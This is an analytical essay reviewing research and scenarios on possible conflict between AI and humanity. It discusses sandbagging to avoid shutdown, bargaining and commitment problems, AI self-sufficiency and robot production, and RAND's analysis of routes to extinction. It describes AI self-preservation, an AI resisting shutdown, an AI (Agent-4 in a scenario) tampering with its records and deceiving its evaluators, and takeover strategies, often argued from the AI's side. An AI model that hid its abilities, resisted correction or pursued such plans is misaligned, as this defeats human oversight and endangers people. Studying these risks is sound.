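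The AI could correct this mistake by showing how strong it was, but people might then shut it down. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* models this problem. In the model, *V* is the value to the AI of staying in operation, and *η* is the chance that a test exposes an AI that is hiding its abilities. Hiding is worthwhile if the AI gives up less than (1 − *η*)*V* to do it. If tests expose 30% of the AIs that hide, an AI should be willing to give up as much as 70% of *V*. A well-intentioned AI might also hide its abilities if it wanted to stay in operation, so catching an AI doing this wouldn't prove that it was misaligned.

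Smarter AIs wouldn't necessarily be better at avoiding such wars. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) attributes bargaining failures to each side's incentives rather than a lack of ability. An AI that can judge its opponent's strength more accurately may also be better at hiding its own.

### Promises that a growing AI can't make

Commitment problems can cause a war even when both sides agree about their odds of winning. Goldstein expects such a problem with an AI that is rapidly becoming stronger.

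Suppose the AI and humanity divide resources worth 100 points now and another 100 in ten years. The AI would have a 30% chance of winning a war today, but a 90% chance in ten years. Each side loses 10 points if they fight a war, and whoever wins a war today gets the resources in both periods.

If humanity fights today, it can expect 70 points in each of the two periods, minus 10 points lost to the war, for a total of 130. To avoid this, the AI could offer humanity all 100 points in the first period. But in the second period, ten years later, the AI could expect 80 points from fighting, so it won't settle for less, and humanity will get at most 20. Peace is therefore worth at most 120 points to humanity, so humanity should attack.

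Both sides would do better under a bargain that gave humanity 140 points over the two periods and the AI 60, since the AI can expect only 50 from a war today. They fight because nothing would make the AI keep this bargain once it was stronger. This is why Fearon blames preventive wars on commitment problems rather than on the growth of one side's power as such.

If the AI can see that humanity is about to attack, it may decide to strike first. It might then start a war it would probably lose, even though it would almost certainly have won if it could have waited ten years.

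Goldstein's historical examples include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor, before Iraq could build nuclear weapons. Some scholars think Germany went to war in 1914 to prevent Russia from becoming relatively stronger. An AI's strength might grow much faster than any country's, and in sudden jumps that leave no time to adjust a deal. The obvious compromises would also change the balance of power. An AI that accepted an off switch would become weaker, and people who let an AI improve itself would make it stronger, so whoever made the concession would have to trust the other side even more.

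Good intentions don't remove the problem, because they can change. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers how the United States could reassure other countries if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. Even if those countries believed the United States had good intentions now, they might doubt that those intentions would last once it could do whatever it liked. People would have at least as much reason to doubt that an AI's good intentions would last.

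*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* recommends finding ways to bind AIs to future terms while humans can still halt their development. Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AIs improve. He also suggests giving them their own territory, such as Antarctica, because he worries that a war between humans and AIs would be hard to limit. Human enemies often spare each other's civilians and cities because each side has some to lose. If AIs have no civilians or cities, humans have nothing equivalent to spare in return.

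He illustrates this with a game in which each side gets 40 points if both fight a limited war and 10 if both fight a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 30. Holding back is the better choice only for a side that thinks its enemy is more likely than not to do the same. Two sides with nothing similar to protect could easily doubt that the other will hold back, and a war that began over an off switch could turn into a fight for survival.

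Goldstein gives good reasons to expect more wars than the simple bargaining model would predict, but he doesn't show how likely a war is. He also treats humans and AIs as two sides, although he allows that the AIs might be a loose group of rebels instead of a state. But governments that needed their own AIs to compete with other governments might not unite against the AIs.

An AI much stronger than the human-level ones he considers might not need to bargain, just as people don't bargain with ants before stepping on an anthill.

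### Would a vastly stronger AI have a reason to destroy us?

Henry Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, doubts that overwhelming superiority would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, imagines a misaligned superintelligence that wants zinc to make paperclips. Humans own the zinc, and the AI doesn't care about them at all. It can buy the zinc or steal it.

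He first considers a world where people can still punish the AI, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity. The AI buys the zinc instead of stealing it if the punishment would be worse for it than paying and people would really carry it out. They will do so only if punishing the AI would harm them less than putting up with the theft.

Next he supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. If it steals everything, people will move to a rival's area and take their productive capacity with them. The AI may take only some of the zinc so that people stay.

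If people have nowhere to go, the AI controls everything they will ever produce. Thompson uses an idea from the economist Mancur Olson: a secure ruler has an interest in keeping his subjects productive, because he lives off what they make. Let *S* be what the AI gets in the first year by stealing everything, *s* what it gets in each later year from people who have little reason to work, and *T* what it gets each year by taxing them. Let *δ* be its patience, meaning how much it values next year's zinc compared with this year's. It will tax people instead of robbing them if

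*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If *S* is 100, *s* is 10 and *T* is 40, the AI must value next year's zinc at least two-thirds as much as this year's. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be more patient than that, since it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. He warns that designing AIs to care only about the short term, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure, could instead encourage them to grab everything at once.

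In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can still protect themselves by producing barely enough to live on, leaving almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Peter Leeson's study of bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

He concludes that the very worst outcome requires three conditions at once: people can't punish the AI, they can't escape to a rival, and the AI is short-sighted. But he has a low standard for what counts as avoiding catastrophe. In his third case, the superintelligence is an autocrat and people are at its mercy. He also argues that an AI that enslaved people would feed them and look after their health to keep them productive. People in these cases are alive but have already lost control to the AI. At most, his argument shows that overwhelming superiority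 wouldn't be enough for extinction.

Thompson's confidence in the AI's patience is also hard to reconcile with titotal's model. An AI can care about the distant future and still be in a hurry if it doesn't expect to be around for it. Competition between AIs lets people leave one AI for another, but it also gives each AI a reason to take what it can now. Suppose an AI values next year's zinc at 95% of this year's, but has a 40% chance of losing its position to a rival within the year. Next year's zinc is then worth only 57% as much to it as this year's (0.95 × 0.6), which is below the two-thirds it needs to choose taxing over stealing.

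### What if human work becomes worthless?

All of Thompson's protections except punishment depend on people producing something that the AI wants. He defends this assumption with comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A superintelligence might be better than people at mining zinc, but it could still leave the mining to them because its computing power would be more valuable for designing tiny machines or planning space travel.

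Horses were in a similar position until engines replaced them. The United States then lost most of its horses and mules, according to *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. Comparative advantage implies that people would still contribute something, but their contribution might be worth less than the land, food and energy they use.

In that paper's model, an AI that doesn't care about people gives them at most the share of resources that matches their contribution. If it would lose 5% of its output without them, it will give them no more than 5% of the resources. Competition between AIs for human workers can't raise the share above this limit. If AI had made resources ten times as productive when people use them, people would need a tenth of the world's resources to live as well as they did before AI, so 5% wouldn't be enough.

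Being worse off than before AI is very different from going extinct, and people might survive on much less than 5%. But once the AI no longer needs them for anything, its only reason to leave them even that would be their ability to damage it. With the same numbers, they could live as well as before only if they could destroy more than a tenth of what the AI would otherwise produce. If the AI were overwhelmingly superior, they presumably couldn't.

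The same change reverses the effect of patience in Thompson's model. In his example, the AI got 100 by stealing everything but only 10 a year afterwards, so it preferred to tax people and get 40 a year. If the AI can replace people with machines that produce 60 a year from the same land, it gets 100 immediately and 60 a year after that, which is always more than it would get from taxes. The further ahead the AI looks, the more it gains by getting rid of people.

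Thompson argues that a self-sufficient AI that is indifferent to everything people own would have little reason to steal from them, though it might harm them by accident, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, but they would have to find something that the AI wanted and couldn't produce for itself. An AI that needs nothing from people may also still want the land they live on. Such an AI isn't indifferent to what they own, so Thompson's reason for thinking it would leave them alone doesn't apply.

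## Who would outlast whom in a long conflict?

Every AI still depends on people to run power stations, replace broken parts and make chips, so an AI that started a war today would be fighting the people it needs. People also depend on computers for many essentials, including wages and tap water. If neither side won quickly, the outcome would depend on whether the AI could go without human labour for longer than people could go without computers.

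### What each side would run out of

| Side | What it needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| AIs | Electricity | Computers stop once batteries and backup generators run out |
| AIs | Data centres | Fewer copies can run |
| AIs | Repairs, and hands to make them | Faults build up in cooling systems, wiring and power lines |
| AIs | New chips | Computing power shrinks over several years as old chips fail |
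| People | Water | They die within days |
| People | Food | They die within weeks |
| People | Electricity | Pumps, refrigerators and hospitals stop |
| People | Trade | Places that import food, fuel or medicine run short |
| People | Communications | Governments struggle to organize relief or defence |

Humans lived without electricity for nearly all of their history, and no AI can run without it. But only about a billion people were alive in 1800, and many of today's eight billion depend on powered pumps, factory-made fertilizer and long-distance shipping. Cutting the power everywhere might defeat an AI but also kill a large part of humanity.

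How much people would have to give up depends on where the AI runs. If it runs only in large AI data centres, people can switch those off without cutting power to their homes. In the AI Futures Project's story of competing AIs, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. The economy falls into disarray, but the public loses less than one might expect, because only 13% of that computing power had been serving customers.

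A shutdown would be far more disruptive if the AI had spread to ordinary computers. Vox points out that models like Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centers at once, and that stopping a rogue AI that had copied itself widely might mean shutting down much of the internet. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the RAND Corporation, examines that response and two others: damaging electronics with an electromagnetic pulse from high above the Earth, and deploying specialized AI against the rogue one. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the paper concludes that none of the three is reliable, and that they could do catastrophic damage or provoke nuclear retaliation.

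People would also find it hard to keep a shutdown going, because each week without banking or deliveries would give governments more reason to end it. The AI could wait, since a copy stored on a disk uses no electricity and degrades slowly. People would have to find and delete every copy, or guard against the AI's return for as long as suitable computers existed.

### When could AIs do without us?

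Ajeya Cotra, whose computing estimates Karnofsky used, has proposed a milestone called a self-sufficient AI population. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defines it as a set of AIs, together with their chips, robots, factories and power supply, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Intelligence isn't enough to meet this definition, because an AI that knew how to run power stations still wouldn't qualify if people were running all of them.

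An AI that killed everyone before reaching this point would also destroy itself, as an AI Impacts essay explains. Power stations need human staff, and countless parts of the grid can break. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, last about five to seven years. Replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever built, with a few key companies at each step and much of the know-how in their engineers' heads.

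Cotra has since separated this milestone from some related ones. She writes in Planned Obsolescence that removing all the humans from farming would still cut output by 100%, because tractors and combine harvesters would sit idle. She says machines reach "adequacy" in an industry when they can produce anything at all without people. That level of production may not be enough for AIs to survive. If chips last six years on average, the AIs must replace about 17% of them every year. If they can replace only 5% a year without people, their stock shrinks by about 12% a year and halves in five and a half years.

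An AI might try to live off what people left behind while it learned to make whatever else it needed. With everyone dead, it would have the world's chips, solar panels and spare parts to itself. If it had ten million chips, which failed at random after an average of six years, and needed only ten thousand to direct its robots, it would have enough for about 41 years. Electricity is the more urgent problem, since the grid would fail long before the chips did. The AI would need its own power supply from the first day, and robots skilful enough to repair each other. If it had only a few robots, one accident might leave it unable to survive.

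AI Impacts regards this as an unacceptable gamble for an AI with long-term goals. The AI could practise first, but people would probably notice an AI making chips or running a power grid more easily than one lying about its intentions. A commenter objects that the essay never tries to solve the problem from the AI's point of view, and so overlooks obvious ways to make it easier. This objection seems fair, because the essay makes a good case that a threshold exists but a weaker one about how hard it would be to reach.

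### The people behind a chip

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* lists more than 44,000 employees and 5,100 suppliers, and sales of 535 systems in the year. These figures leave out the suppliers' own suppliers, the staff of the factories that use the machines, and everyone who mines the materials or supplies the factories with power. But an AI that only wanted to keep existing factories running could manage without the many ASML employees who design and sell new products.

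Nobody has carefully counted how many people AI depends on. In a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses tens of millions, and says she would like someone to map the whole system and track the number as it falls (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*). Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because so much of the work depends on knowing things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

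Cotra answers that chip factories can't keep up with demand, so companies have a strong reason to train AIs to do this work before any conflict starts. She adds that AIs may become so good at learning that they could begin badly and improve by trial and error.

The number of human workers AIs need matters long before it reaches zero. If they needed only a few thousand, they might get by with people they had bribed, deceived or threatened. Lee can imagine people wearing cameras and earpieces and following an AI's instructions at least ten years before robots can do everything humans do. He still thinks the AI would need tens of millions of them, because the work is so scattered. If a mine in Chile needs a person, that person has to be in Chile. *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay on how AI could speed up physical production, predicts that AI-directed human labour will come before fully automated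 factories, because it requires better thinking but not better robots.

An AI could therefore rule the world without being self-sufficient, as long as it kept enough people alive and working. It would need to become self-sufficient before it could get rid of them.

### How fast could robots replace the workers?

Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026). Companies also sold almost 250,000 professional service robots, most commonly for transport and logistics. Manufacturers still have only 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees. Most of these robots are arms that repeat a few movements in one place, and none could walk to a broken power line and repair it.

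Humanoid robots might be able to take over manual work from people, but they are still rare. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, estimates how many robots factories could produce if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Possible yearly output by the end of 2030 |
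|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | About 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5 to 10 million |
| Four-legged | About 81,000 | 10 months | 2 to 15 million |
| Drone | About 16 million | 33 months | 100 to 500 million |

Denain and Rivière consider the low end of each range clearly achievable, while the high end would take a more ambitious expansion. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. The scarcest parts are precision gears for the joints, which currently limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. They also warn against trusting the six-month doubling time, because most buyers today want humanoids for research or publicity.

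Suppose that 40 million full-time workers keep today's AIs running. A robot that worked around the clock at a human pace would do the work of more than four of them, so about 9 million robots could replace them all. Factories would need more than 500 years to make that many humanoids at the 2025 rate, but one or two years at 5 to 10 million a year.

This assumes that the robots last. Lee stresses that a human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot may need repairs after a few days. If factories make 10 million robots a year, about 50 million can be working at once if each lasts five years, but fewer than 200,000 if each lasts a week. A robot workforce can grow only if the robots make their replacements faster than they wear out. Lee's doubts about durability look harder to answer than doubts about how many robots factories could build.

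In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-making organization Coefficient Giving, expects very fast growth once AI can do all the cognitive work that people do. Using US government tables of what 402 industries buy from each other, he calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year without any new technology, because it could use its output to build more machines and robot workers. Growth would be slower at first, with total output taking several years to double and electricity generation about four. According to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo thinks superintelligent AIs could convert car factories and create a robot economy within months.

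One of Binder's arguments doesn't apply to a war against humanity. He says that if robots can do 19 of every 20 tasks, production can grow twenty-fold, because the people freed from those tasks can all do the remaining one. But an AI that had killed those people would have nobody to do it, and if that task was essential, being able to do the other 19 wouldn't save the AI.

These estimates also don't account for an enemy that tries to stop the factories or builds its own. Suppose AIs control one-thousandth of the world's industry and double it every year. They will catch up with everyone else in about ten years if everyone else's industry stays the same size. If people's automated factories also double every year, the AIs will still have only a thousandth as much after ten years. A long conflict helps the side whose industry grows faster, which may not be an AI confined to a hidden base.

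Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years, and possible within five. Lee puts the chance below 10% for the next twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. Cotra attributes robots' limited usefulness mostly to their poor brains, which are improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies limit them too. He once visited a company whose delivery robots seemed about to spread everywhere without needing any great technical breakthrough. Six years later the company has grown a lot, but the robots still aren't everywhere.

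### Robots without nanotechnology

Alexey Turchin's *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* considers what an AI would need in order to kill everybody and go on ruling the planet. Many stories about this rely on nanotechnology, machines built atom by atom that can copy themselves. With it, the AI could prepare in secret and strike everywhere before anyone fought back, and it wouldn't need human workers or vulnerable data centres afterwards.

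Many readers doubt that such machines are possible, or that an AI could be clever enough to design them. Turchin therefore imagines a world with no nanotechnology and no vastly superhuman AI. In this scenario, an AI takes over one country with the help of human allies and rules it through a puppet leader. It builds robots there that build more robots, until it no longer needs people. Then it attacks the rest of the world with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and drones.

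The AI needs the robots only if its goal is both to kill everyone and to survive. Turchin notes that without them it could still rule by enslaving people, or kill everyone and itself. The word "require" in his title is therefore too strong if the question is only whether an AI could cause extinction.

The plan is most vulnerable during the second step. Turchin guesses that building the robots might take about a year, and that chip factories would be the main difficulty. In Binder's model, output takes several years just to double, even with investors across the economy funding automation. One country working in secret would probably take longer. Turchin admits that the robot economy would be hard to hide, and that other AIs could use the delay to take over other countries.

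Turchin also thinks the robot economy would have to become about as large as the whole world economy. If so, the AI in his scenario needs no superior technology but ends up roughly as strong as everyone else combined, which is close to what the milder superiority claim requires. But an AI may not need an economy that large to be self-sufficient. If it ran fewer copies of itself on older kinds of chips, it might need only a small part of today's industry. Cotra similarly places bare self-sufficiency well before the point at which AIs and robots outdo people at every physical task. Turchin's figure makes more sense as an estimate of what the AI would need to win his final war than as the minimum it would need to keep the machines running.

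### A struggle with no dominant side

The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario describes a conflict in which nobody is strong enough to win outright. The main differences from *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario, are that the leading American company is only a month ahead of two domestic rivals and that its misaligned AI, Agent-4, resists when the government orders a shutdown. The smaller differences are assumptions that aligning AI is slightly easier, that the US government reacts somewhat more competently, and that AI persuasion matters more. The story is set in 2027, which wasn't the group's median forecast for superhuman AI, and it assumes that AI improves extremely quickly.

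After allying with the leading Chinese AI, Deep-2, Agent-4 publishes itself on the internet and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It claims that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and offers to help their countries keep up. More than a dozen governments start using it. Agent-4 also secretly helps criminal groups, which makes governments more eager for its help in fighting crime. The United States punishes countries that host Agent-4 and offers the others a share of 15% of its AI computing power if they accept inspections.

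Agent-4 and Deep-2 gain control of many conventional weapons and prepare biological ones, but they fail to break into any country's nuclear command system. They put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. They would gain more weapons by waiting, but the United States has far more computing power and is using it to improve its own AI, Elara-3, which sides with humans. The two AIs expect to fall behind, so they try to start a world war among humans.

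Iranian drones hit an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if the United States continues to advance its AI. The United States strikes back at Iran but goes no further, on Elara-3's advice. With no world war to exploit, the misaligned AIs offer to leave Earth alone in exchange for three-quarters of the rest of the universe. Elara-3 and the White House accept.

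The two sides enforce the deal with a new AI that runs on specially made chips. Producing enough of them takes most of a year. For the first few months, the countries involved have to switch off most AI computing, cut the fast connections between the remaining chips, and keep the public under intense surveillance in case somebody is hiding a data centre or a weapons laboratory.

Elara-3 gives up three-quarters of the universe to two misaligned AIs, a surprisingly large share given that they would probably lose a war. In the bargaining model from the theory of war, a side with a 10% chance of winning can get 75% only if war would harm its opponent as much as losing at least 65% of everything at stake. According to the author, Elara-3 hates the death and destruction of war and would rather accept a smaller share than risk losing everything, while the misaligned AIs care much less about risk.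 A weaker side can therefore get a great deal from a stronger enemy that has more to lose.

Kokotajlo, who helped with the scenario, says the events seem a bit too fast and the treaty a bit too optimistic, although similar things often happen in the group's role-playing exercises. The author thinks the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and chose the peaceful ending largely because it was easier to work out. The story is therefore poor evidence about who would win such a conflict.

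### AIs on the human side

In the story, Elara-3 matters because people couldn't have kept up with Agent-4 alone. The author argues that an AI on humanity's side has two advantages. It can tell the truth about itself, which is easier to defend under long questioning than a lie, and if people believe it, they can give it their computers and factories.

A misaligned AI has advantages too. It can break laws and lie without asking anyone's permission, whereas Elara-3 has to consult humans before important decisions. It can also concentrate on the attacks that are hardest to defend against. The author thinks Agent-4 and Deep-2 would eventually have won this way if Elara-3 had taken longer to overtake them.

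People would also have to know which AI was on their side. In the story, the government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other for a week. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, and human experts find the results ambiguous. Agent-4 and Deep-2 also give subtly bad advice to the governments that rely on them.

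Relying on AI for defence would also make it harder to shut a hostile AI down. Elara-3 needs data centres, chips and electricity, just as its enemies do. A government that shut down every large computer would lose its best defender. If it kept some running, it would have to make sure that none of them hosted a hostile copy.

### An AI that doesn't care whether it survives

An AI's dependence on people gives it a reason not to kill them only if it wants to keep running. AI Impacts acknowledges this and compares an AI that killed everyone before it could sustain itself to a person who commits murder and then suicide. It considers such an AI less likely than one that kills to gain power. The usual reason to expect an AI to turn on humanity is that it has long-term goals and wants resources to pursue them. An AI without long-term goals would have less reason to preserve itself, but also less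 reason to kill anyone.

That covers AIs whose aims merely happen to conflict with ours, but not an AI that wants people dead as an end in itself or obeys a person who does. It also leaves out an AI with a goal it can finish. If it needed to run for only two more years, it wouldn't have to replace chips that last six, though it would still need electricity and some repairs.

Such an AI would need to be self-sufficient to keep lasting control, though not to cause human extinction. But if its attack killed most of the workers who kept it running and left some people alive elsewhere, it might shut down before it could reach the survivors.

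## How hard is it to kill every human being?

Killing everyone is very different from killing most people, because a small number of survivors might be able to rebuild the population. In May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They didn't count the collapse of society as extinction, however many people died in it.

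According to Vermeer in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity." They thought people were too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. They tried to prove themselves wrong by working out how an AI might use nuclear war, pathogens or climate change to kill everyone.

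The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to refute. A weapon that gave an AI a one-in-five chance of killing everyone would be a dreadful risk, but not a conclusive one. The test also covers only the three means the team considered. The Existential Risk Observatory, which works on threats of this kind, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that the team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these. The objection is fair, though it is hard to know how much weight to give a weapon that nobody can name.

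### Nuclear weapons, pathogens and a hotter planet

Nine countries together have a little over 12,000 nuclear warheads. To kill all 8.2 billion people directly, each warhead would have to kill nearly 700,000 on average, and much of humanity lives in villages and small towns. The RAND team considered fallout and nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. Even if an AI tried to create as much smoke as possible, Vermeer writes, there would be less of it than the ash from the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. There also aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

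The team didn't rule out an AI starting a nuclear war. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, they examined three ways it might happen: a government could give AI a role in launch decisions, an AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could take control without permission. The Observatory notes that the report treats deception and unauthorized control as serious risks. But even an AI that controlled every warhead on Earth would probably leave survivors because the weapons' reach is limited, so better hacking or deception wouldn't help it cause extinction.

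Pathogens worried the team more. No natural plague has come close to ending the species, but Vermeer says people could probably engineer a disease to be nearly 100% lethal, and an AI could spread it quickly around the world. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, and the AI would have to reach them too. The team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out, according to the report as quoted by The Sociable.

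Ordinary global warming, even if an AI sped it up, would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles. But some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. According to The Sociable, the report calls this a "potential falsification of our hypothesis" but adds that it is unclear how an AI would help bring it about.

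That last finding weakens the case that extinction requires a vastly superior intelligence. The scenario that came closest to refuting the hypothesis depends mostly on factories. Someone would have to run an enormous industry for a purpose everyone else would want to stop, and keep international monitors from noticing or acting. Humans could in principle do this without AI, and the best protection against it may be that they have no reason to.

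### How few people are enough?

If a disease killed 99.99% of the world's 8.2 billion people, 820,000 would still be alive. Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 3,000, an attack would have to kill about 99.99996% of humanity. The disease would leave more than 270 times as many survivors.

A minimum viable population is the smallest group with enough genetic diversity to sustain itself. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied civilizational collapse for the Forethought Foundation, puts it at 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes, even lower than Vermeer's estimate. A smaller group wouldn't necessarily die out. She points out that the world's ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers grew rapidly.

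These figures are only about genes. A thousand people can have all the diversity they need and still starve.

### Would a collapse finish the job?

Rodriguez asked whether each of three catastrophes would lead to extinction within about a generation. She assumed that civilization's essential systems, such as industrial farming and electricity, had failed everywhere.

| Initial deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Would humanity go extinct? |
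|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage and severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage and temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

Her main reason for optimism is what she calls the grace period, when survivors can live on what the dead left behind. Even the scarcest supplies would in theory last 800,000 people at least 50 years. Much of the food would spoil sooner, but she expects people to have a decade or more to learn to farm, fish and hunt.

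Survivors of a catastrophe might struggle to feed themselves. More than a hundred members of the Franklin expedition, who were fit, trained and well supplied, died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did. But Rodriguez estimates that between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers, who already know how to grow food where they live. Humanity would be better prepared if some of them survived than if only office workers did.

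Survivors in very small groups would also have to find other groups. If the 800,000 were spread evenly over the world in groups of ten, each group would have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another. Groups of a hundred would have to cross an area about the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. Rodriguez thinks they would find each other within a generation, since people would gather around water and old cities, and could light beacons or repair radios.

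However, fear of infection could keep small groups of survivors apart. The RAND team expects isolation to save people from a pandemic, but if these groups avoided each other for decades, some would become too inbred or too small to survive. Rodriguez doubts that thousands of groups would all stay apart that long.

At least one group is very likely to survive as long as the groups' fates are independent. If each of *n* groups has a chance *q* of dying out, the chance that they all do is *qⁿ*. With groups of 1,000 people, this gives the following results.

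| Survivors | Groups | Extinction if each group has a 90% chance of dying out | Extinction if each group has a 99% chance of dying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 8,000 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 800,000 | 800 | Practically zero | 0.03% |
| 80,000 | 80 | 0.02% | 45% |
| 8,000 | 8 | 43% | 92% |

Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. By that estimate, an attacker counting on hunger and bad luck to kill the survivors would first have to kill between 99.999% and 99.9999% of humanity.

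Her estimates rest on quick research. She spent about an hour on whether survivors could withstand natural disasters, and she calls the whole study a first step. She also left out a second catastrophe. The RAND report, as quoted by The Sociable, warns that a much smaller humanity would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe."

An AI that was still hunting for survivors would be a second catastrophe of this kind, and it would make the groups' fates depend on each other. Suppose 800 groups each have a 99% chance of dying out from ordinary hardship. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is about 0.03%. If there is also a 10% chance that a hostile AI finds and kills everyone, the total rises to about 10%, and the number of groups hardly matters. Dispersal therefore protects humanity better against droughts and epidemics that strike at random than against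 an enemy that is looking for people.

### The four things an AI would need

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to exterminate humanity. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

| What the AI would need | Does this take overwhelming superiority? |
|---|---|
| The aim of causing extinction | No, a weak AI could have it |
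| Control of key physical systems | No, if people have already given the AI access |
| Human help, and concealment until it is too late | It takes great skill, but only in persuasion and secrecy |
| The ability to carry on without people | It takes machines that can replace human workers, though they need not outmatch humanity at the start |

The team made the aim a requirement because they thought none of their scenarios could happen by accident. But people have unintentionally driven many animal species extinct by taking over their habitats. The prepotent AI that Critch and Krueger describe wouldn't need to want anyone dead either, but it would have to keep changing the planet for years while people did everything they could to stop it. An AI that kills everyone as a side effect may therefore need more power than one that sets out to do it.

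An AI could control physical systems by taking over machines that people had already connected to computer networks. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries." The AI wouldn't need its own industry to build those robots, because it would be taking over ones that people already owned.

The Observatory thinks the RAND team overstated the importance of robots, since an AI could hire or persuade people to do the physical work. This is right about the early stages. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI already outperforms professional canvassers at getting people to donate money. The helpers also wouldn't need to know what they were helping with. The argument is less convincing for the last stage, because the helpers would be dying too.

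A project gets harder to keep secret the longer it takes. If an AI has a 5% chance of being found out each month, it has a 54% chance of staying hidden for a year but less than a 5% chance of staying hidden for five years. The industrial gas scenario looks especially difficult for this reason. Today's systems would probably fail at any of these projects. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), they would have to get much better at hiding their actions, evading oversight and planning over long periods, among other things, before humanity could lose control of them.

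The ability to keep operating without people comes closest to overwhelming superiority. Vermeer thinks an AI would need this ability because society would collapse before everyone was dead, and the AI would still have to kill the survivors. Even so, the AI wouldn't have to be stronger than humanity is now. Ten thousand armed robots would be one for every 820,000 people alive today, but one for every 82 survivors of an attack that killed 99.99% of humanity. The survivors would also have lost their factories, air forces and satellites. An AI could therefore start out much weaker than humanity and become overwhelmingly superior through a successful first attack.

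An AI that can keep itself running could use time to make up for a lack of strength. If 8,000 groups of 100 people were hiding, the AI would need about a 99.99% chance of finding each group to have an even chance of finding them all in a single search. If it instead searched every year, and each time found half of the groups that were left, about one group would remain after 13 years. After 20 years, the chance that any remained would be below 1%. Real survivors would move, learn to hide and have children, so this example is too favourable to the AI. Still, the AI would need a nearly perfect search only if it were going to shut down within months.

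Some routes to extinction may not need this ability. According to The Sociable, the report's minimum requirements for the climate scenario are large-scale manufacturing, concealment and the aim of extinction. Gases that last for centuries would keep heating the planet even if the AI were gone. So Vermeer's conclusion that an AI must have all four things seems too strong, at least for an AI that isn't trying to survive.

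Vermeer doesn't think this justifies halting AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and research on AI safety. Apart from the safety research, these measures would remove means of mass killing that an attacker could use without being very powerful.

### Ruling first and killing later

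The Observatory thinks the RAND team made a more basic mistake. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. They show enough strength and do enough damage to make resistance look pointless. An AI could take control of humanity in the same way, and could then cause extinction by any means and as slowly as it liked. If so, it doesn't matter how hard it would be to kill eight billion people who are free to run, hide and fight back.

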